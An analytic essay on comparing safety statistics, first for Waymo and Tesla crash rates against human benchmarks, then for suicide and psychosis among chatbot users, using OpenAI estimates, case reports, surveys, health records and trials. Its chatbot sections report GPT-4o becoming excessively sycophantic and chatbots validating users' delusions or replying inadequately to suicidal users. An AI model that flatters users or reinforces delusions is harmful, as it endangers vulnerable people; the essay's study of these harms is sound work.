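Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact that caused damage. One report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers in California and Texas generally have to report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, and many don't report even then.

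Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, along with two that had no usable description. This left 736. The three authors read the company's written account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name. At least two of them had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They always counted an airbag deployment as a reason to call, but usually not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

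They judged 22 percent of the crashes to be possibly police-reportable, including those they marked "maybe". Driverless Waymo cars were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06. The crash counts also depend heavily on the threshold for including a crash.

| Waymo driverless crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
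|---|---|---|---|
| All in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Possibly police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is a bad comparison because its Waymo figures include scrapes that are missing from the human figures. Choosing between the other two rows is a matter of judgement, and the paper uses the one less favourable to Waymo.

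The judgements seem reasonable. Federal data record police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes judged reportable and 16 percent of those judged unreportable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar rule, and the model classed 27 percent of a comparable set as possibly reportable. Jang also found that the method can miss relevant facts, because the companies write the accounts and sometimes leave out details recorded elsewhere in the same filing. In 7.5 percent of the crashes with a recorded injury, the model judged the crash unreportable and the account didn't mention the injury.

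Some crashes may therefore be missing from the 64. But the true number would have to be about 203 for Waymo to match the human rate, and omissions on the scale Jang found for injuries would not bring the count close to that.

The study isn't wholly independent of Waymo, since it had to rely on the company's mileage figures as well as its accounts. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rates for its competitors.

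### Why the San Francisco figures disagree

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35 percent lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction there. Most of the gap arises because the two figures count different crashes. The 35 percent figure includes crashes of every severity (1.56 per million miles for Waymo and 2.40 for human drivers), while Waymo's figure includes only injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found rates of 0.31 and 1.27 per million miles, a reduction of about 76 percent.

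The remaining difference, between 76 and 90 percent, comes mainly from the figures for human drivers. Waymo's human benchmark of 6.71 is about five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busiest parts. Waymo also corrects for unreported crashes, and IIHS doesn't. Without that correction, Waymo's benchmark would fall to about 4.6, so geography probably explains much of the rest. The two sources also cover different years, and Waymo counts injuries that the IIHS method leaves out.

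The 35 percent figure probably understates Waymo's advantage. Human drivers around San Francisco had almost the same rate of recorded injury crashes as those in Phoenix (1.27 against 1.33), but only about half the rate of all recorded crashes (2.40 against 4.63), most likely because many minor crashes around San Francisco are missing from the police data. Arizona also had a lower damage threshold for reporting, $300. The local benchmark made Waymo look worse than a national one would have, since 2.40 is well below the national rate of 3.3.

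In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but it was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, it would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with the 84 percent reduction in injury crashes shown above.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from Waymo, its then competitor Cruise, the insurer Swiss Re, IIHS and several universities have tried to agree on how to make these comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE), meaning studies that compare the record of automated vehicles with a benchmark. The checklist reflects the views of companies with a stake in the results as well as those of outside researchers. Waymo says it is now being developed into an international standard.

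The first recommendation is to use comparable crash and exposure data for automated vehicles and human drivers. The data should have similar reporting thresholds and road types, and crashes should not be confused with crashed vehicles. If some bias remains, researchers should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated vehicle look worse. Counting the "maybe" cases in the IIHS study is an example of such an assumption. Researchers should also prefer outcomes they can measure directly and state the statistical uncertainty.

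Other recommendations concern disclosure. A study should name its data sources, describe where and how the vehicles operated, and explain each step well enough for someone with the same data to repeat it. It should also include a table showing the make-up of both groups, so readers can see, for instance, whether one group did far more city driving.

The checklist also warns against drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones, because their causes often differ. It recommends measuring crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system averages 1 million miles between crashes and its benchmark averages 750,000, while a second system averages 500,000 and its benchmark 250,000. Both systems beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50 percent fewer.

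Which drivers belong in the benchmark depends on the research question, and the checklist doesn't specify them. Researchers have to state a specific question and limit their conclusions to it.

### Rival comparators

| Comparator | Question it answers | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| All local drivers | Do these cars crash less than the traffic around them? | Police records and mileage |
| Sober, attentive drivers | Do they drive as well as a person can? | Simulated crashes |
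| Drivers of newer cars | Is there a benefit beyond modern safety equipment? | Insurance claims |
| Ride-hail drivers | Are they safer than the service they most resemble? | An early San Francisco study |
| Public transport | Could a city save more lives another way? | Death rates of drivers and riders |

Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers because it wants to measure their effect on existing traffic. The usual objection is that this sets the bar too low, because drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers cause more than their share of crashes, so a typical driver is safer than the average suggests. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, mentions that the people in the comparison are sometimes impaired, tired or inattentive. Teoh and colleagues regard both how people actually drive and how well a person could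 drive as legitimate benchmarks.

Waymo assesses how well its cars avoid collisions using a model of a better driver, who is unimpaired and watching the conflict develop. In a separate study, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These are the company's own simulations, and they don't give a crash rate for careful drivers. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, which nobody records locally.

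We can still calculate how safe careful drivers would have to be to match Waymo. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers do 10 percent of the driving and have half of the injury crashes. The other drivers would then have about 2.1 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 68 percent lower. For the careful drivers to match Waymo, the bad 10 percent would have to account for about 84 percent of injury crashes. Comparing Waymo with careful drivers can therefore shrink its advantage considerably, but only an extreme concentration of crashes among bad drivers would eliminate it. If the bad drivers had half of the crashes, a system only 20 percent better than the average driver would be less safe than the careful drivers.

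The same is true of newer cars. Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Relative to all drivers, Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury, as Jang's paper on insurance pricing summarises the results. Relative to cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer claims than the whole fleet. That barely affects Waymo's result, but it would wipe out the apparent benefit of a system that was only 15 percent safer than the average car. (Liability claims also depend on who was at fault, so they measure something different from crash involvement.)

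Ride-hail drivers are arguably the closest match, since they also carry passengers around cities all day. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) based its human benchmark on records from Uber and other ride-hail services in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate over about a million driverless miles was lower than that benchmark, while Cruise's over about three-quarters of a million was much higher. "Driverless cars" was therefore a poor reference class for predicting either company's crash rate. Waymo says there are still no public data on ride-hail mileage and crashes across a wide range of severities.

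Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues for comparing self-driving cars with public transport rather than human drivers. It cites the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport riders. This comparison makes sense for a city deciding what to invest in, but less for a passenger without access to public transport. Litman's figure can't be compared directly with Waymo's 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, because he counted deaths among the people travelling, whereas Waymo counts crashes that seriously hurt anyone, including pedestrians.

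Streetsblog also points to harms that crash rates leave out, such as blocked emergency vehicles and extra traffic from cars driving around empty. It cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 percent more time empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. At Waymo's reported crash rates, the extra driving would increase injury crashes only if more than five miles of Waymo driving replaced each mile of human driving, but this calculation doesn't account for congestion.

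Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that 28 percent of driverless-car crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. Having fewer people exposed is a real benefit for a pedestrian or a city, but it is irrelevant to a passenger deciding whether to get in. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

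Waymo also says that these comparisons are not meant to show that its cars are safe enough, which is a question about acceptable risk.

### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's figures need more care because its driver assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), require a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. The crash rates therefore measure the driver and the system together. The driver also decides when to switch the system on.

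*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined Tesla's reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, in which Teslas on Autopilot had on average 43 percent fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. But a study of 28 cars, most of them Teslas, suggested that 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. In a large study of ordinary American drivers, crashes of roughly the severity Tesla counts were about twice as frequent per mile off the freeway as on it.

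Goodall recalculated both rates as if 28 percent of the miles had been on freeways, the share in that larger study. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. With 93 percent of those miles on freeways and a crash rate twice as high on other roads, that implies about 22 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 45 on other roads. Reweighting those rates gives 38.6. The same method raises the manual driving rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, so the reduction in crashes with Autopilot shrinks from 51 to 22 percent. Across all the quarters, the average reduction fell from 43 to 10 percent, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot had the higher adjusted crash rate.

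These adjustments assume that crash rates differ between road types by as much for Tesla drivers as for other drivers. Goodall also adjusted for age, because Tesla owners are concentrated between the ages of 50 and 70, and this raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11 percent. The age adjustment matters when comparing Teslas with the general public, but has little effect on the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving.

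Tesla later changed its comparison group. In January 2023, it merged manual driving with and without active safety features into one category and revised its past figures (Goodall, 2024, *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*). For the first quarter of 2021, the old crash rates for manual driving were 48.8 with the features and 102.2 without. The new combined rate was 101.6, which would imply that almost none of the manual driving used the features. Yet earlier research found that most drivers leave such features on, and Tesla's automatic braking turns on at the start of every drive. The new figures made Autopilot's crash rate for that quarter appear 79 percent lower than the rate for manual driving. Goodall considered several explanations but could not establish which was right.

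As of March 2026, Tesla again separated the categories, comparing Full Self-Driving to manually driven Teslas with and without active safety features, and to a US average. It called the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid". To get the US average, it divided the miles driven by all vehicles by an estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one vehicle was towed away. It had no matching national figures that separated highways from other roads, so it split the average using the pattern in its own manually driven cars.

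In a June 2026 letter drawing on a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected to comparing Teslas with the US average (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They pointed out that Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag deploys, while the national figure includes many milder crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Tesla's cars are also much newer than the average American car, which is more than 12 years old according to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*.

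Tesla's own numbers support the objection. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives one major collision per 660,000 miles for the US average and one per 855,000 for Teslas driven manually without active safety features. By this measure, Teslas without either system have 23 percent fewer major collisions per mile than the average vehicle. Whatever the cause, Full Self-Driving can't explain that part of the gap between Teslas using it and the US average.

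The comparison within the fleet shows a smaller benefit. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of evidence for regulators, reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions with the system on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. That is a 1.7- to 3.2-fold reduction, whereas the senators quote Tesla executives as saying the system is ten times safer than human driving. According to zecar, Tesla made the same stricter comparison in its European figures of July 2026, and counted both kinds of driving in the same countries over the same period.

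Even this comparison may favour the system if drivers take over when the road gets difficult. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving if the system was on within the previous five seconds, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver took control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla would count it as a crash under manual driving.

Mismatched comparisons can also be unfair to Tesla. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average American driver, which makes the robotaxis look four times worse. But the 14 crashes came from federal reports, which can include very small incidents. If only 22 percent were police-reportable, as in the IIHS study, about 3 would remain, or roughly one every 260,000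 miles, and the gap would disappear. The true share is probably higher, because the federal threshold for reporting rose in June 2025, around the time the service began. Someone could check by reading the accounts of the crashes, as Teoh and colleagues did, but the senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts those details.

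## What should suicide and psychosis among chatbot users be compared with?

A robotaxi company knows how far its cars have driven, and police records give a crash rate for human drivers. Nobody has published equivalent figures for chatbots. The closest are estimates from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is the most widely used. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. (Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood.)

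OpenAI described the conversations as "extremely rare". The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the same percentages to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. Both descriptions are accurate, since 1.2 million people is only about one in 670 users. The share is useful for estimating how likely a particular user is to be in crisis, but planning crisis services requires the count.

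Both numbers count people who reveal distress to ChatGPT. Some of them may have opened the app because they were already in crisis, so neither number measures harm done by ChatGPT.

The rate also depends on whether one counts users or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of users and 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a critic who counts users can quote a rate seven times as high as a defender who counts messages.

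The estimates are also sensitive to false alarms, as OpenAI explains in a footnote. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 users really show signs of psychosis, and that a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 50 others. It would be right about more than 99.9 percent of users, but the measured rate would be 0.07 percent instead of 0.02 percent, and over two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for its own detector, and warns that its estimates may "change materially" as its methods improve.

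### How drug safety monitoring handles case reports

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Millions of people take a medicine, some of them fall ill, and regulators have to work out whether the medicine was responsible. They usually start with case reports from doctors and patients, which they treat as signals, or reasons to investigate. These reports can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported, and publicity can increase the number of reports even if the danger hasn't changed.

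The largest collection of such reports on chatbots comes from a support group, the Human Line Project. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted through the group's website, about half of which concerned someone other than the person submitting. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four accounts reported a death by suicide. Every account came from someone who had come forward to report harm, and nobody verified the accounts. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and say the findings don't show how common the harm is or what causes it.

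The collection is still useful as a signal. Most of the harms that people could date began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. Morrin and colleagues point out that the timing could also just reflect growing use, but it gives investigators a specific version of GPT-4o to examine.

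News reports are a weaker source. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. It advises caution about descriptions of users' dependence on chatbots because they come from journalists and families. The psychiatrist John Torous says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that what clinics and emergency departments are seeing "seems very different" from the press accounts.

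After a signal, an analyst estimates how many cases would have occurred anyway. The analyst multiplies the background rate by the exposure to get an expected number, then divides the observed number by the expected number. If 100,000 people take a drug for a year and the background rate of some illness is 20 per 100,000 a year, the expected number is 20. If 60 of those people fall ill, the observed-to-expected ratio is 3, and the drug needs a closer look.

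The ratio works only if the observed number includes every case among users, whether or not anybody blames the drug. This is a problem for "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions linked to chatbots. It could not exist before chatbots did, so its background rate is zero by definition and a single case would make the ratio infinite. But people had delusions about radio and television long before they had them about AI. Torous and his colleagues distinguish cases in which a chatbot is the catalyst, amplifier, co-author or merely the object of a delusion. If it is merely the object, the person might have been just as ill without it and had a delusion about something else. The ratio therefore has to count all psychosis among chatbot users, and no study has done that.

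Even a high ratio might reflect who uses the product. Drug researchers often deal with this by comparing patients who take different drugs for the same condition. The equivalent for chatbots would be to compare users with people who take the same worries to a search engine, an online forum or a friend.

That comparison can still fail if people start using the product because they are becoming ill. Someone with an undiagnosed brain tumour may take painkillers for the headaches, and a careless analyst would then conclude that painkillers lead to tumours. A psychiatrist quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls the link between psychosis and heavy chatbot use a "chicken and egg" problem.

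Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a standard questionnaire to identify those at elevated risk of psychosis. People at elevated risk were no more likely than the others to have tried chatbots, but among those who had, 22 percent used them several times a day, compared with 10 percent of the low-risk group. Of the people who used chatbots several times a day, 47 percent were at elevated risk, compared with 26 percent of less frequent users. Heavy users would therefore probably have more psychosis than light users even if chatbots had no effect. The survey measured use and risk at the same time, so heavy use may also have raised some people's scores.

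### How many cases to expect without any chatbot effect

The expected number of psychotic disorders is easy to calculate, at least roughly. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies from many countries and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years. (One person followed for a year contributes one person-year.) With 800 million users, that gives

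800,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 213,000 new cases a year

with no chatbot effect. That is about 4,100 a week among people who use ChatGPT, and some of them will have talked to it about their delusions. The same logic applies to suicide. If the background rate among users were 10 per 100,000 a year, there would be 80,000 deaths a year among them without any contribution from chatbots. A steady supply of tragic cases involving ChatGPT users is therefore what we should expect whether or not it is dangerous.

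The 213,000 figure is the number of cases expected from the background rate, so it doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If ChatGPT raised the rate of new psychotic disorders by 5 percent, more than 10,000 extra people would fall ill every year, which would be a very serious harm for one product. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the background rate runs from 22.0 to 31.7, or from 176,000 to 254,000 cases, which is too wide for an increase of that size to be noticeable.

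The true uncertainty is wider still, because rates of psychosis vary by place, age and sex. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* (Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues, 2017) used the same methods in 17 places in Europe and Brazil and found crude rates from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 61.4 in southeast London. Among 800 million people, those rates would give about 50,000 and 490,000 cases. Across the whole study, the rate was 61.0 for men aged 18 to 24 and 27.0 for women of the same age, so the expected number also depends on who uses ChatGPT. Most of the research in the 2019 review came from Europe and all of it covered people aged 18 to 64, whereas ChatGPT has users all over the world, including teenagers.

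Counting new diagnoses also misses some of the possible harm. It leaves out people who already have schizophrenia and whose delusions get worse after months of chatbot use. It also misses cases where a chatbot causes someone to fall ill at 27 instead of 30, because the total is the same once the records cover both years.

Comparing OpenAI's 560,000 people a week with the 213,000 new cases a year doesn't show that ChatGPT users have far more psychosis than expected, because the two figures count different things. Multiplying 560,000 by 52 widens the gap to 29 million against 213,000, but someone who is ill all year can be counted 52 times in the first figure and only once in the second, or not at all if the illness began earlier. OpenAI also counts people whose conversations show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not a clinician has diagnosed them.

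A weekly figure is better compared with the share of people who are ill in a typical week. When rates are stable, that share is roughly the rate of new cases multiplied by the average length of the illness. At 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, it would equal OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent if the illness lasted about 2.6 years on average. OpenAI's figure therefore isn't obviously too high, but it isn't evidence of safety either, because nobody knows how many people with psychosis use ChatGPT or reveal their symptoms to it, or how many of OpenAI's flags are wrong.

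### A survey of friends and family

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to measure directly how common AI psychosis was in 2025, when there were no other estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes how he asked his blog's readers to take a survey without telling them the subject, so that people with a story to tell wouldn't be more likely to answer. He got 4,156 responses. The main question was whether the respondent, or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis.

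Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such people, which makes 623,400 in all. The respondents reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

He also tested the method on traits whose frequency is known. From respondents' reports, he estimated that 0.3 percent of people have an identical twin and 1.2 percent are called Michael, against true figures of 0.4 and 1.3 percent. This suggests that 150 contacts is about right. But friends nearly always know a person's name and often don't know whether he has delusions. The test can't detect the cases they don't know about, or those where they wrongly blame a chatbot for an illness that had begun earlier.

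Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to involve something like psychosis.

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Psychotic illness before using AI | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but major risk factors | 19 |
| No known risk factors, odd beliefs but mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors, now fully psychotic | 6 |

Alexander's strict estimate includes only the last row, which is a tenth of the cases, so he puts the rate at about 1 in 100,000 people a year.

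His estimates differ tenfold only because they use different definitions of a case. The strict definition is questionable because it excludes people with risk factors, such as drug use or post-traumatic stress disorder, who became psychotic after using a chatbot. The chatbot could still have caused their psychosis, just as a medicine could cause strokes only in people with high blood pressure. But even the six cases that meet the strict definition might have happened without a chatbot, because people with no known risk factors sometimes develop psychosis.

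If chatbots caused all of the strict cases, they would add about 1 case per 100,000 to a background rate of 26.6, an increase of about 4 percent. Among 800 million people, that would be 8,000 cases a year. An increase of that size would be hard to detect in national statistics, so Alexander's survey could be right even though no rise in psychosis is visible.

Alexander says his readers may be unrepresentative, though he isn't sure in which direction, and he offers the numbers only as order-of-magnitude estimates. They have proved reasonably accurate at that level of precision.

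### Health records

Health records rely on the judgement of clinicians rather than friends. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for words related to AI in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, and read the matching notes. The notes of 28 patients, or 0.013 percent of the 215,712, described chatbot use that had made psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for something ordinary, like finding recipes.

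Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 percent of the ordinary users and 29 percent of those with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues conclude that patients may be particularly vulnerable early in the illness. But clinicians probably also ask more about a patient's recent life when the illness is new, and so would be more likely to learn that the patient had used a chatbot.

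A patient having a first psychotic episode may also have had earlier psychiatric problems. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. That fits Alexander's finding that most cases involve people with a history of illness or clear risk factors.

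A similar Danish study, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse. Most often this involved delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg", because chatbot use appears in a record only if someone thought to write it down. Such notes have become more common, and he attributes part of the rise to growing awareness among staff. Some patients also used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms.

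Both studies share that weakness, and neither can show that the chatbot caused the harm. Neither compares its patients with similar patients who didn't use chatbots. Their counts probably understate how many patients had trouble involving a chatbot, but they could understate or overstate how many a chatbot made worse, since some of the patients counted would have deteriorated anyway.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 percent "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages, but these percentages measure different things.

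| Source | Who is counted | Out of whom | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users | One week | 0.07% |
| Jongsma and colleagues | People with a new psychotic disorder | General population aged 18 to 64 | One year | 0.027% |
| Astral Codex Ten | People whose friends or family noticed AI psychosis | Respondents' contacts | About a year | 0.012% |
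| Aarhus University | Patients with possible harm from chatbots | Psychiatric patients | Nearly three years | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis chatbot use made worse | Mental health patients | Over three years | 0.013% |

The Danish share matches OpenAI's figure for users exactly, but only by coincidence. The Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years, while OpenAI's is a share of everyone who opened ChatGPT in a week.

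Surveys of clinicians use an even looser outcome. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, a third of the 93 professionals who answered said yes to a question about treating patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced. The summary describes that third as having met someone who uses AI for mental health purposes, which is a much more ordinary event. The respondents were also members of a society for digital psychiatry who chose to reply.

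### What experiments can measure

Random assignment can distinguish the effects of chatbot use from differences in who chooses to use chatbots, because chance decides who uses them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others and spent more time with people. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on treating a chatbot as a companion.

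This is good evidence that ordinary chatbot use can increase loneliness, but we can't safely infer anything from it about psychosis or suicide, which are too rare to study in a trial of this kind. At the background rate, researchers would need about 98,000 people in a two-week trial to expect one new psychotic disorder.

Other experiments test the chatbot instead of the user. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reports on a study that gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 prompts suggesting psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length and language. Two clinicians rated the replies independently. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic prompts than for the neutral ones. GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, gave less appropriate replies nine times as often to psychotic prompts as to neutral ones.

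Those ratios show that ChatGPT handles psychotic prompts much worse than ordinary ones, but they are large in part because neutral prompts are very easy to answer acceptably. Someone deciding whether a person with delusions is better off without ChatGPT would want to compare its replies with those of a friend or an online forum. A bad reply also may not cause harm, and the study didn't follow any users to see what happened to them.

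### A falling rate and a rising total

Can anyone say whether the problem is getting better or worse? Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to answer this for conversations about suicide and self-harm. They begin with a template called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe, which forces an analyst to say exactly what is being counted. Their question has these parts:

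- Subject: conversations between US users and conversational AI systems.
- Opportunity: the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- Risk event: the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.
- Timeframe: a calendar year.

The risk event here is an inadequate reply. Nobody has to come to harm for a conversation to count.

Public databases of AI incidents were little help in counting cases. The OECD's database contained one distinct case in 2024 and three in 2025, after the researchers had removed duplicates and general news stories. Another database's total was two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Much of that increase came from an entry for OpenAI's own statement about its users. Judged by such totals, a product looks thousands of times more dangerous when its maker publishes its figures.

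Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimates from other sources. They scaled up ChatGPT's weekly user count to cover rival services, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. They assumed that 18 percent of users are American, which gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these counts by OpenAI's 0.15 percent to get the number of conversations. Finally, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate that 60 percent of replies were inadequate until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

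| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Inadequate replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Inadequate replies per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down 44% |

The rate fell by almost half, but the total rose by two-thirds because the number of conversations tripled. (The paper gives the change in the rate as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the division should be 1.7/3, which is about 0.57. The totals in the table give 0.56.) Someone in crisis was more likely to get an adequate reply in 2025 than in 2024, but more people got an inadequate one. A company checking whether its safeguards work would look at the rate, while a health service would care more about the total.

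Mengesha and colleagues class this pattern as "mitigating", their term for growing exposure with a falling rate of harm. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 percent, "escalating" 9.8 percent, and "unclassifiable" 31.6 percent.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the fall in the rate. The 0.60 for 2024 is the assumed share of inadequate replies, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of the three shares assumed for that year. Those shares come from conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to go wrong, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. If each true share were a tenth of the assumed one, the trend would be the same, but the totals would drop to 240,000 inadequate replies in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025.

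The trend depends on which of OpenAI's tests we use. A drop from 60 to 8 percent is a reduction of 87 percent. But when OpenAI asked clinicians to compare the October 2025 model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found only 52 percent fewer undesired answers. Starting from 60 percent, a reduction of that size would leave 29 percent at the end of the year.

The choice between 8 and 29 percent affects the weekly trend as well as the yearly average. The paper's inputs give about 31,000 inadequate replies a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025. On these figures, the weekly number rose and then fell to slightly below its starting level, even though the total for 2025 was much higher than for 2024. With 29 percent instead of 8, the December figure would be about 105,000, more than three times the starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge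 that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

They also apply OpenAI's single estimate of 0.15 percent to every month of both years, so the tripling of conversations comes entirely from growth in users. If the people who joined in 2025 were more likely than earlier users to talk to a chatbot about suicide, exposure grew faster than the table shows.

### Companion apps and teenagers

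The most doubtful assumption is that what holds for ChatGPT holds for every other service and every age group. ChatGPT's share of users fell to about 60 percent over these two years, so a growing part of the estimate depended on this assumption.

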